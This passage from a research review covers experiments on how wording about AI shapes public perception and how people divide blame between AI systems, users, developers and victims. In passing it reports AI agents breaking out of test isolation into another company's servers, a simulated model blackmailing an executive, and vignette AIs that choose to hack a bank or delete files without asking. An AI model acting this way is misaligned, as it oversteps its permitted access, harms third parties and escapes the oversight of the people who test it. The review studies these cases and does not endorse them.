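In every experiment, people who saw more harm in AI were also more likely to support bans (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58), so it may seem odd that describing AI as autonomous increased perceived harm but not support for bans.

The results are compatible with either a very small effect on policy views or none. If a description affects support for bans only by making AI seem more harmful, its effect on that support should be roughly its effect on perceived harm multiplied by the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans. For Experiment 1 this gives 0.28 × 0.51, or about 0.14, and the observed effect was 0.12. An experiment with 254 people is too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. For Experiment 4 the same calculation gives about 0.06, which is too small to detect reliably even with 1,451 people.

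The policy questions, such as whether to ban AI-enhanced humans, were also a poor match for the story. Someone alarmed by an office assistant that turns itself on might instead want a law requiring an off switch or tests before release.

The results for sentience are harder to explain, because support for bans rose in Experiment 2, fell in Experiment 3 and did not change in Experiment 4. Pauketat and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the reversal. ChatGPT had changed the news about AI by the time of Experiment 3, and that experiment labelled autonomy and sentience as separate, which may have clashed with how people normally think of them. But Experiment 4 dropped the labels and the original effect did not return, so the labels can't fully explain the reversal. The effects are small enough that chance could account for much of the pattern.

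People may also base their policy views on something other than fear. The message-testing firm Engagious (2026) found that its respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. But Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which describing a robot as autonomous raised both perceived threat and support for halting robotics research. A description can apparently shift policy views when the policy concerns the thing described.

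### Changing only the wording

Critics of humanlike language usually object to sentences such as "the model thinks about the problem" in otherwise factual articles, arguing that the verb misleads readers about what the system is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

The researchers took three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. They turned each set into two packets of seven to eight pages with the same content but different wording. In the more humanlike version, they used verbs that people associate with human activity and presented the AI as acting. In the less humanlike version, they used plainer verbs and presented the AI as something that people use. For example, "AI is crafting content" might become "AI is being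 used to produce content". In one packet they wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other version they referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers recruited Americans without a computer science background through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, between January and May 2026. After they had excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 remained, of whom 718 had read one of these four packets. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The questions yielded 13 outcomes:

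- how responsible the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself are for harm (three outcomes)
- whether humans might lose control of AI
- whether AI will match human doctors and teachers, and whether people would prefer it to them (four outcomes)
- whether AI will replace human experts, and whether it can substitute for human company (two outcomes)
- an average of these six answers about replacing people
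- how much safety testing can achieve
- whether AI is good or bad for society

Hou and colleagues then compared how much the answers changed in the humanlike and plain groups. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence for "no effect". A Bayes factor of 6 in favour of "no effect" means the results were six times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made a difference of a size the researchers had specified as plausible. They treated factors below 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

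When both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between about 4 and 9. The evidence was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. There was moderate evidence of no effect even on the rankings of who is responsible for harm, although one of the plain packets repeatedly named companies as the ones using the software to influence people. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, favouring no effect on seven outcomes and remaining inconclusive on six.

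These factors depend on the effect size assumed to be plausible. Hou and colleagues expected effects of about half a point on a five-point scale. When they reran the language model analysis assuming effects half that size, only two of the 13 outcomes still gave moderate evidence of no effect. The study is therefore evidence against humanlike verbs causing large immediate shifts in opinion, but it provides little evidence about shifts of a tenth of a point. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the one autonomy had on perceived harm in Experiment 4.

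An earlier experiment on trust had a similar result. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote short pitches for 16 invented products and arranged them in eight pairs, such as two drone systems or two health apps. They gave one product in each pair, assigned at random, a humanlike description and the other a plain one. Each of the 954 participants chose between the two products in every pair. When people chose the product they would trust for their own use, they picked the humanlike description 2,544 times (51%) and the plain one 2,441 times (49%), a difference well within chance.

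There were exceptions. People preferred humanlike pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in the first of the two studies they preferred plain ones for drones. The preference for humanlike pitches is more credible, because it remained, though weaker, when the researchers used a different kind of humanlike language for those products. The drone result did not appear again. With so many products, age groups and types of language to compare, a few significant results would turn up by chance. Participants' comments also suggest that many hardly noticed the wording, since they trusted neither product and picked the one that could do less damage.

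### Texts that warn of danger

To test whether opinions could change at all in a single sitting, Hou and colleagues also gave 97 other participants a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article on warnings by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

This packet lowered readers' ratings of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points, both on five-point scales. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. Results for most other outcomes were inconclusive.

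The analysis compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the questions about safety testing changed in between. But the change in questions can't explain the fall in their confidence, because readers of the four neutral packets answered the same questions and their confidence in testing rose by 0.13 to 0.27. Relative to those readers, the ones who read about the dangers also seem to have become more worried about losing control of AI, an effect the before-and-after analysis could have missed. Agreement that humans may lose control fell in every group, probably because the later questions were more extreme (one was about whether humans might become unable to turn AI off), but it fell by only 0.14 after the danger packet, against 0.29 to 0.75 after the neutral ones.

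Larger experiments with proper comparison groups also found that frightening content affects people's views. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants in total. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the two experiments that measured belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe, the existential-risk items raised it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias and job losses, which stayed higher than concern about existential risk throughout.

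A live event can apparently have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

More fear does not necessarily produce more political action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, in a test of messages on 1,063 respondents, existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. In the first round of its own tests, Engagious cited warnings by AI executives, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The full extent of the Hugging Face incident became known while the firm was rewriting its script for the second round, and it changed the script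 as a result, evidently expecting a real event to persuade people whom the warnings had not.

### Claims about abilities and choices of verb

The Corion experiments and the study by Hou and colleagues changed different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether descriptions matter. Pauketat and colleagues changed what participants learned about the system. They described Corion as able to set its own goals in one version and unable to in the other, so a reader who believed the text had good reason to see the two differently. Hou and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed mainly the verbs. Readers of both versions learned that a language model can answer questions and write essays, and they seem to have based their opinions on that.

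The two studies also measured different things. The very large effects in the Corion experiments were on how much of a mind people attributed to Corion, and Hou and colleagues did not ask this about the systems their readers saw described. Humanlike verbs could still make a particular system seem more minded without changing opinions of AI in general. The two studies' most similar measures were of how dangerous people consider AI, and on these the Corion effects were also small.

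*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described the making of a picture either as the work of a human artist using AI as a tool or as the work of an AI artist. The second description led people to assign more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had developed it, and less to the human artist, with effects of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The two descriptions differed in more than wording, because calling the AI the artist also suggests that the human did less, which is a claim about what happened. The words "agent" and "tool" may affect readers mainly when readers take them as information about who did the work.

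Direct experience of a system may also limit how much a description of it affects people. Banks and Li had people read either that a chatbot companion had a "deep mind and emotion" or that it had no mind or emotion, then talk with it for 15 minutes. The first description made participants somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in tune with the chatbot, but no more inclined to think that it could enrich their lives. The claim was much blunter than any in Hou and colleagues' packets, but its effect was still modest. Hardly anyone will have such first-hand experience of a model that broke into a company, so readers of incident reports depend more on the description.

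An incident report resembles the Corion texts more than the neutral packets, because it contains news about what a system did. If OpenAI had removed every "believed" and "concluded" from its account of the Hugging Face case, readers would still have learned that its agents worked together for days to get into another company's servers. These experiments suggest that such facts would be the main reason the models seemed like agents, and that the verbs would add little on first reading.

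All of the wording studies measured opinions within a single session. Hou and colleagues point out that humanlike language might have a larger effect on people who meet it every day for years, and that even a small shift could matter across a whole population. Their study also used articles that were neither for nor against AI. A reader who is already alarmed by a break-in might respond more strongly to "escaped" than a calm reader of an explainer does to "thinks". Nearly all of these results come from Americans on paid survey sites, who tend to be younger and more educated than the public.

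### "Rogue" or "misconfigured"

The 2026 incidents made this a practical question. In *‘Going rogue’*, published in Fortune on 7 August, Ahmed (2026) asked whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", but acknowledges that such language still needs controlled and long-term research. No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to "rogue" and "misconfigured" versions of the same incident report, so proposals for how newsrooms should word these stories rest on indirect evidence.

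An experiment that simply swapped "the model went rogue" for "the test was misconfigured" would be poorly designed. The first phrase implies that the model did something its makers had tried to prevent, while the second implies that a person made a mistake. If readers reacted differently, researchers could not tell whether the cause was the tone or the different account of what went wrong.

A better experiment would vary the facts and the wording separately. Participants would read about an invented company whose model entered another firm's systems during a test. In half of the reports, the company would have left an internet connection open by mistake, as in the Anthropic cases. In the other half, the model would have got past isolation that was working, as in the OpenAI case. For each version of the facts, some participants would read that the model "went rogue", "decided" and "escaped",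 and others that it "malfunctioned", "executed" and "gained access". The word "misconfigured" could appear only in the reports with the open connection, because it would be false in the others.

Researchers would then ask participants how much agency and experience they see in the model, and how dangerous they find it and AI in general. The policy questions should fit the event, such as whether the law should require an independent check of the isolation before a hacking test. Participants would rate each party's blame on a separate scale.

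The experiment would need about 1,300 people for each style of wording, or 2,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 0.11. Testing whether wording matters more when the model defeated its isolation would take about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size. Asking the same people again a week later, and giving some of them several reports to read, would show whether any effect lasts or builds up. Present evidence suggests that readers' reactions will differ more between the two sets of facts than between the two styles of wording, though none of the existing wording experiments used a report of an AI that had just broken into someone's systems.

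## Experiments on dividing blame between AI, users and developers

The experiments on wording mostly measured how people see AI. Other researchers have measured blame directly by telling people about an AI that did harm and asking how much blame each party deserves. Carro and Lagnado's story, in which an AI breaks into bank accounts to carry out a harmless request, is the closest to the 2026 incidents.

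### A harmless request and a hacked bank

In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI weighs various options, decides by itself that hacking is the best one, and breaks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. Participants rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100 for how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without Brown and without the AI.

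About 690 British and American adults took part in the five studies. In Study 1, 50 people read the basic story and on average gave the AI 78 points of blame and Brown 45. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the losses (68 versus 38). When they explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of the explanations mentioned intention or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken rule.

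In Study 2, Carro and Lagnado varied who had chosen the goal (getting money) and who had chosen the means (hacking).

| Who chose what | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

The AI hacks the same bank in all three versions, but people blamed it 27 points more when hacking was its own idea, a large effect (d = 0.86). The 37-point fall in blame on Brown is less informative because his conduct also changed. In the version where he chooses the means, he is a "malicious user" who orders a crime, while in the next he only asks for money. People could be expected to blame him less for that, whether or not the AI's decision shields him.

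People blamed the AI about as much when it also chose the goal. In that version, Brown just tells the AI that he would like to fund a political campaign, and the AI starts seeking money and power on its own. People apparently cared about who decided to commit the crime, which was the AI in both versions. Most of the models in the 2026 incidents chose only the means, so these results suggest that the public would blame them about as much as models that also chose the goal.

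Brown still got an average of 49 points of blame when he had asked for nothing. Asking how much blame someone deserves may suggest that they deserve some, which would push all the ratings up, so the differences between versions are more trustworthy than the absolute levels. The standard deviation for Brown's blame was also over 30 points in the two versions where he meant no harm, so an average near 50 includes many people who thought him nearly innocent and many who thought him very guilty.

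### The same act by a human

In Study 3, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The AI either told him to hack the bank or told him to make money, in which case he came up with the hacking on his own. Comparing Studies 2 and 3 shows how much people blame a human and an AI for doing the same thing.

| Role in the story | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
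|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Only asks for money | 50 | 26 |
| Is asked for money and decides to hack | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role. The gap was widest, at 40 points, when the hacker was following orders, and narrowest, at 20 points, when the hacker had decided on the crime alone. Carro and Lagnado think people see an AI as less free to disobey. A human can refuse a criminal order, so obeying it looks like a choice, whereas an AI that obeys looks more like a tool. People excuse the AI less when it makes the decision itself, but they still blame it less than a human.

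The human and AI figures come from separate experiments, and participants in Study 3 were about seven years older on average than those in Study 2. This makes the comparison weaker than one within a single randomised experiment, though age is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

### Adding a developer and taking the AI apart

Study 4 is the most relevant of the five because it added the AI's developer to the story, and the 2026 incidents involved companies more than users. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer knows from its own tests that the system can suggest ways to attack banks, but releases it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer has failed to run adequate security tests, and Brown is out grocery shopping while the AI works.

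When Brown ordered the crime, participants gave him 88 points of blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. When the AI chose the crime, and so acted most independently, they blamed the developer most, with 82 points, compared with 68 for the AI and 36 for Brown.

Carro and Lagnado also compared these ratings with those from Study 2, which had no developer. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, adding the developer lowered blame on Brown from 50 to 36. Blame on the AI fell from 74 to 68, which was not a significant change. They conclude that adding a human party reduces blame on other humans but not on the AI.

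The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The fall in Brown's blame was barely significant (p = 0.044), and his blame did not fall significantly more than the AI's. The stories also differed in other ways. In Study 2, Brown says in court that he wanted the money for a political campaign, which may have made him less sympathetic. Studies 1 and 4 left this out, and his blame was only 9 points lower in Study 4 than in Study 1, where it was 45. That difference could easily be chance. But leaving the AI unsupervised should have made Brown look worse, which may have hidden part of a real effect.

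The result of Study 5 is more reliable. This study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When the AI chose to hack, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame, the language model 70 and Brown only 28, clearly below both earlier figures for Brown. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people hold each contributor less responsible when an outcome has more of them. But the two components averaged 75 points, about the same as the undivided AI, so only Brown's blame fell. Perhaps the longer technical explanation made him seem less connected to the crime.

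Neither change reduced the blame on Brown when he had ordered the hacking. His blame rating was 87 in the original story, 88 with a developer added and 93 with the AI split in two. Adding parties seems to reduce blame only for a person who meant no harm.

If blaming one human party reduces the blame on another, a company under criticism would gain more by blaming another company than by blaming its own model. Meta's statement that Irregular had misconfigured the test would then protect Meta better than a statement that its model had gone rogue. No experiment has tested this with two companies.

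### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Participants in the bank studies always knew who had decided what. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied cases where this is unclear, and their results at first appear to be the opposite of those from the bank studies.

In four studies, a total of 1,801 English speakers read about a team of two that processed loan applications at a bank. An internal investigation later found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against some clients or lending clients more than they could repay. Nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Half of the participants read about a person whose teammate was an AI system, and half about a person whose teammate was another person. They then divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on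 the person).

| Study | Whose responsibility | Paired with an AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant's own | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious error | An employee's | 65 | 51 |
| 2, filing error | An employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | The participant's own | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Another person's | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | The participant's own | 56 | 45 |

Participants assigned the person about 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human. They did so even when they imagined themselves as that person, although people usually like to shift blame away from themselves. In Study 1, they still assigned the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility, so the finding there is only that they took more of it themselves than they did with a human colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the four studies, that is, publicly commit to their hypotheses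 and analyses beforehand, but the effect appeared in all of them.

A single slider cannot show whether people judged the human more harshly or the AI more leniently, but the role swap in the bank story suggests that at least part of the effect comes from leniency towards the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues expect that the effect could reverse if the AI had broad authority to act or if the human had to follow strict procedures. The Zonda story comes close to the first case, because the AI there can act freely and does, so the two sets of results are compatible. People mostly blame whoever decided to do the harmful thing if the story makes that clear, and otherwise seem to assume that the human was in charge.

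*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* describes an experiment in which about 300 people read about a legal decision made with low, moderate or high AI involvement. From low to high involvement, the average responsibility participants assigned on a seven-point scale fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9 for the human and rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8 for the AI. The scenarios also gave the human less authority as the AI's involvement increased, so participants had good reason to hold the human less responsible.

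When the cause of a failure is uncertain, people may even blame a machine less if it seems intelligent. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 Japanese participants play a money game with a human, a robot and a computer. The researchers told them that past players had averaged 500 yen, but arranged the game so that they would always earn less. Participants then rated how far they and their partner were responsible. They held the robot less responsible relative to themselves the more capable of thought and planning it seemed (a correlation of −0.43), but more responsible the more capable of feeling it seemed (0.34). Kawai and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to believe that an intelligent robot caused the failure. The sample was small and neither correlation was significant for the computer, so this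 is only a hint that perceived agency does not always increase blame.

### Robots and driverless cars

Older experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame a machine more than a human. Malle and colleagues (2015) found that people blamed a robot more than a human for declining to sacrifice one person to save several. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for polluting groundwater. Studies of cars have variously found that people blame the machine more than, less than, or about as much as a human driver.

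Stuart and Kneer had 513 Americans read about Jarvis, who spreads a new fertilizer on a farming company's potato fields. In different versions of the story, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knows or doesn't know that the fertilizer pollutes groundwater. Either many people fall ill, or rain dilutes the pollution and nobody does. Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a firm or a robot. Participants also said that the robot knew about the pollution about as much as the human and the firm did, even when they could choose the more cautious statement that it "had information".

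If people treat an AI's knowledge this way, a company that says its model believed it was in a simulation, as Anthropic did at first, offers the public an excuse for the model. Stuart and Kneer did not test whether such a claim also excuses the company.

Oddly, Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed the robot less when its actions made people ill than when they did no harm. They favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human who is "really" responsible. But they asked only about the robot, Jarvis, and not about the company that used it. The effect was also barely significant when the robot was described as knowing of the risk, and not quite significant when it wasn't. The bank studies give this explanation little support too, since people blamed the AI nearly as much when there was a developer to blame as when there was none.

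Blame for car crashes depends heavily on whether a human is also driving. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, told 198 people in one study and 317 in another about crashes caused by a lone driver, either a human or an automated system. People blamed the machine somewhat more for the same mistake. They also thought the machine was likelier to make a mistake, so higher expectations don't explain the extra blame. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard. Participants also rated only the driver, so anyone who thought the manufacturer was at fault could record this only in the machine's score, which may have raised it.

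Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied cars with two drivers, a main one and a standby who can take over. When only one driver made a mistake and the car killed a pedestrian, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human (53 out of 100) or a machine (50). When both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less. They gave an automated main driver a blame rating of 57 if a human on standby had also failed to react, but 68 if the standby was another machine.

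These machine scores average the ratings for the car and for the company behind it, so the study shows that a company can benefit from sharing control with a fallible human. Awad and colleagues mention the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, after which the press paid much attention to an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, although people who supervise automation for a long time tend to lose track of the road. Elish called this pattern the moral crumple zone.

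Most of the 2026 tests had no human partner of this sort, so the studies of shared control apply less to these incidents than to everyday accidents with AI agents, in which a customer may have clicked "approve" shortly before the damage.

### Giving the AI a personality

These experiments all varied what the AI did or who else was involved. Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have and asked whether this makes it a scapegoat for the humans behind it.

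In Joo's first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real cases, such as one about a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had, then divided 100% of the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI got 8%, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. People who rated the AI's mind one point higher on the seven-point scale gave the AI about 4 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

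These were only correlations, so Joo next manipulated the AI's apparent mind. In Study 2, Joo told 163 people about an AI that gave important people priority for COVID-19 vaccines or censored news. In one version the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who owns a dog and enjoys hiking, and whose favourite film is *Star Wars*. In the other it was a nameless program. This time participants rated each party's blame on a separate seven-point scale. Blame on the AI rose from 2.4 to 3.0 when it had a personality. Blame on the company also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, but not significantly.

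Study 3 returned to having participants divide up 100% of the blame. The 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. One version called the AI Tony and described it as a guitar-playing "fun-loving guy" who can make intentional decisions. With this description, the AI's share of the blame rose from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Both differences are significant in a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, but would not be in the usual, stricter two-tailed test.

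Participants therefore assigned the company less responsibility only when they had a fixed amount to divide, so this is weak evidence for scapegoating. Joo also urges caution, noting that the results depend on how the studies measured blame and that the company always got more of it than the AI.

Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A talking AI called Tony would have seemed more far-fetched then, and people today might react to it more strongly or be used to it.

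### Autonomy or mind

People blame an AI more when it makes its own choices or seems to have a mind. The effect of autonomy looks larger. Letting the AI choose to hack the bank raised its blame by 0.86 standard deviations, while the personalities in Joo's experiments raised it by about 0.35. The comparison is uneven, though, because an AI that decides to commit a crime has done something different from one that follows an order, while in Joo's experiments Tony does exactly what the nameless algorithm does.

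Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether people hold humans more responsible than AI because they see humans as more autonomous or because they see more of a mind in them. In Study 2, participants rated which team member was freer to act, and they saw the human as much more autonomous than the AI. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of extra responsibility assigned to the human. In Study 4, participants saw less of a mind in the AI than in a human colleague, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that perceived autonomy explains the extra human responsibility and that mind perception does not.

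The studies did not test autonomy and mind perception on quite equal terms, and no study measured both. Participants rated autonomy on the same kind of slider as responsibility, with the human at one end and the teammate at the other, but they rated mind on an ordinary scale and only for the teammate. A general tendency to move sliders towards the human would therefore link autonomy and responsibility even if the two judgements were unrelated. Participants may also have decided first that the human was responsible and then inferred that the human must have been free to act. Even on the reading most favourable to autonomy, it explains a little under half of the effect.

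It is also hard to change how autonomous an AI seems without changing how much of a mind it seems to have, and vice versa. In the Corion experiments, calling an assistant autonomous made people see much more of a mind in it. Carro and Lagnado's AI "took the initiative" and Joo's Tony can make intentional decisions, and both descriptions imply autonomy and a mind. Even in Joo's Study 2, where the personality consists mostly of hobbies, Tay "determined" who got vaccines, while the nameless program "was used to determine" it. Readers could take the second wording to mean that people had made the decision.

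An older result is clearer evidence that autonomy itself affects blame. According to Kawai and colleagues, Kim and Hinds found that people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy had not contributed to the outcome, so a wrong choice by the robot cannot explain the effect.

Current evidence best supports the view that people blame an AI mainly when they think it chose the harmful act, and that humanlike traits add a smaller amount of blame. If so, arguments about whether AI is conscious should have little effect on how much people blame it for an incident.

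### Does blaming the AI excuse its developer?

The theories of blame do not settle whether, when people blame an AI more, they blame the humans less, more or just as much. The table shows the most directly relevant results.

| Experiment | What changed | Blame on the AI | Blame on the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado, Study 2 | The AI, not the user, chose to hack | 47 to 74 | User: 87 to 50 |
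| Carro and Lagnado, Study 4 | The same, with a developer in the story | 49 to 68 | Developer: 78 to 82, not significant |
| *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* | The AI took over more of a decision | 2.0 to 4.8 (of 7) | Human: 5.6 to 3.9 |
| Joo, Study 2 | The AI had a personality | 2.4 to 3.0 (of 7) | Company: 5.6 to 6.0, not significant |
| Joo, Study 3 | The AI had a personality | 6% to 10% | Company: 29% to 23%, fixed total |

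People received less blame when the AI had taken over their decisions. The user no longer chose the crime, and the human in the legal case had less say. The AI's choice may have shielded them from blame, but participants would also have blamed them less if they were judging each party on its own conduct, because these humans had done less.

Developers are a better test because they act earlier, so the AI's later decision doesn't change whether a company skipped its security tests. Blame on the developer did not fall when the AI chose the crime, though the published averages are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 13. Joo's second study also found no fall, and its results are compatible with anything from almost no change to a rise of 0.8 on a seven-point scale. Neither study rules out an effect, but together they make a large drop in blame on developers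 unlikely, at least when participants can rate each party freely.

Two other findings fit this. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes research by Shank and DeSanti (2018) that used stories based on publicised AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, people saw more wrongdoing by the AI but no more by the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Joo cites earlier research in which people blamed manufacturers or governments more for a crash when the vehicle was more autonomous, which supports the prediction that blame rises. No study seems to have found a comparable fall in blame for a developer when each party was rated on a separate scale and no human shared control.

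In Carro and Lagnado's Study 4, the developer knowingly released a dangerous system in one version and neglected to test it in the other, which complicates the comparison. Most people would probably consider the first worse. If so, the developer should have received less blame for negligence, and something else, possibly the AI's autonomy, kept the blame from dropping. It is equally possible that participants saw little difference between the two.

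These results suggest that many people would heavily blame both OpenAI's models and OpenAI for the Hugging Face incident, as the path model allows.

The developer in the bank story was at fault in both versions, so the study cannot show how people would judge a developer that had tested thoroughly, kept its monitors on and still lost control of its model. An AI's own choice would be most likely to excuse its developer in that case.

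## Mock juries and liability when people blame an AI

Under current law, an AI cannot be a defendant or pay compensation, so a jury cannot assign it fault the way a participant in an experiment can give it 74 points of blame out of 100. Jurors have to assign any fault they would like to place on the AI to the company behind it, the person who used it, or the person it harmed, who then receives less compensation.

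To find out where the fault goes, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans through Prolific to act as mock jurors. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published the results in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

### Four accidents that each cost $100,000

The mock jurors first learned a simplified version of American negligence law. They were to find a party at fault only if it had been careless, the harm would probably not have happened without that carelessness, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each juror then judged two of four invented lawsuits. In each lawsuit, a victim who had lost $100,000 sued both the user of an AI called GenAIZ and the company that built and deployed it.

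- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice, once with GenAIZ and several times with other software, and posts the recordings on a forum. A scammer plays one of them to her husband, who pays a ransom. Nobody knows which recording it was.
- **Weight-loss plan.** GenAIZ produces a safe diet and warns people with kidney conditions to see a doctor. The user passes it on to a friend and recommends fasting as well. The friend, who knows he has bad kidneys, ignores the warning and ends up in hospital.
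- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to GenAIZ. The company trains the AI on it, and GenAIZ later reproduces long passages for strangers, which costs the author a book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix a slow website. It finds the server full and deletes old files without asking, most of which belong to a neighbour's shop.

In the first phase, jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second, they learned that the AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the remaining three. In the third, they learned how the division of fault determines the payout and could revise their answers while a calculator showed the amount.

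Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Each juror judged two cases, and the AI was given some fault in 97 of the 389 records (25%). The rate was about 38% in the two cases where GenAIZ leaked the novel or deleted the files, and about 12% in the two where nothing showed that it had contributed to the harm.

Some of these jurors treated the AI as independent of its maker. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss and assigned no separate blame to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

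### Seeing a mind in AI and finding it at fault

At the end, jurors rated how much the AI systems they use in their own lives can plan and control themselves (agency) and feel pain or pleasure (experience). The fault they had assigned to GenAIZ correlated at only 0.12 with the agency ratings and 0.11 with the experience ratings. Both estimates are compatible with zero, and the data rule out a correlation above about 0.26.

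This counts against the simple idea that people blame an AI because they think of it as a person. Nyilasy and colleagues likewise found that mind perception did not predict how people divided responsibility between an AI and a human colleague.

The test has weaknesses, though. The agency score came from two questions that did not measure agency very reliably, and correcting for this would raise the correlation to about 0.15. Two-thirds of the jurors rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero, so those ratings had little variation to correlate with anything. The questions were also about products such as ChatGPT, while the judgments of fault were about GenAIZ. Someone who sees no agency in a chatbot that drafts emails may still see some in a program that decides by itself to delete a shop's records.

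The path model of blame did better. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of parties that a juror thought had caused the harm unintentionally. When the juror thought one party met more of the model's two conditions (it should have prevented the harm, and it could have), that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. The model was much worse at predicting how much fault each party received. Parties that a juror judged identical on these questions received shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

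### Where the AI's share goes

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that jurors first place on the AI and then move to the victim or user instead of the deployer. Measuring it requires deciding where the fault should have gone, and they use two standards for this.

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share. Any net increase for the victim and user is then leakage:

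Absolute leakage = (victim's new share − victim's old share) + (user's new share − user's old share)

This equals the AI's old share minus whatever the deployer gained. The proportional measure assumes instead that all three parties should grow by the same factor once the AI is gone. Each party's expected share is its old share × 100 ÷ (100 − the AI's old share), and leakage is whatever the victim and user receive beyond that:

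Proportional leakage = (victim's new share − victim's expected share) + (user's new share − user's expected share)

Three jurors in the manuscript case happened to start from the same division: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Under the absolute measure, the deployer should get 55%. The proportional measure divides each remaining share by 0.85, giving about 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the deployer and 41.2% for the user.

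| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
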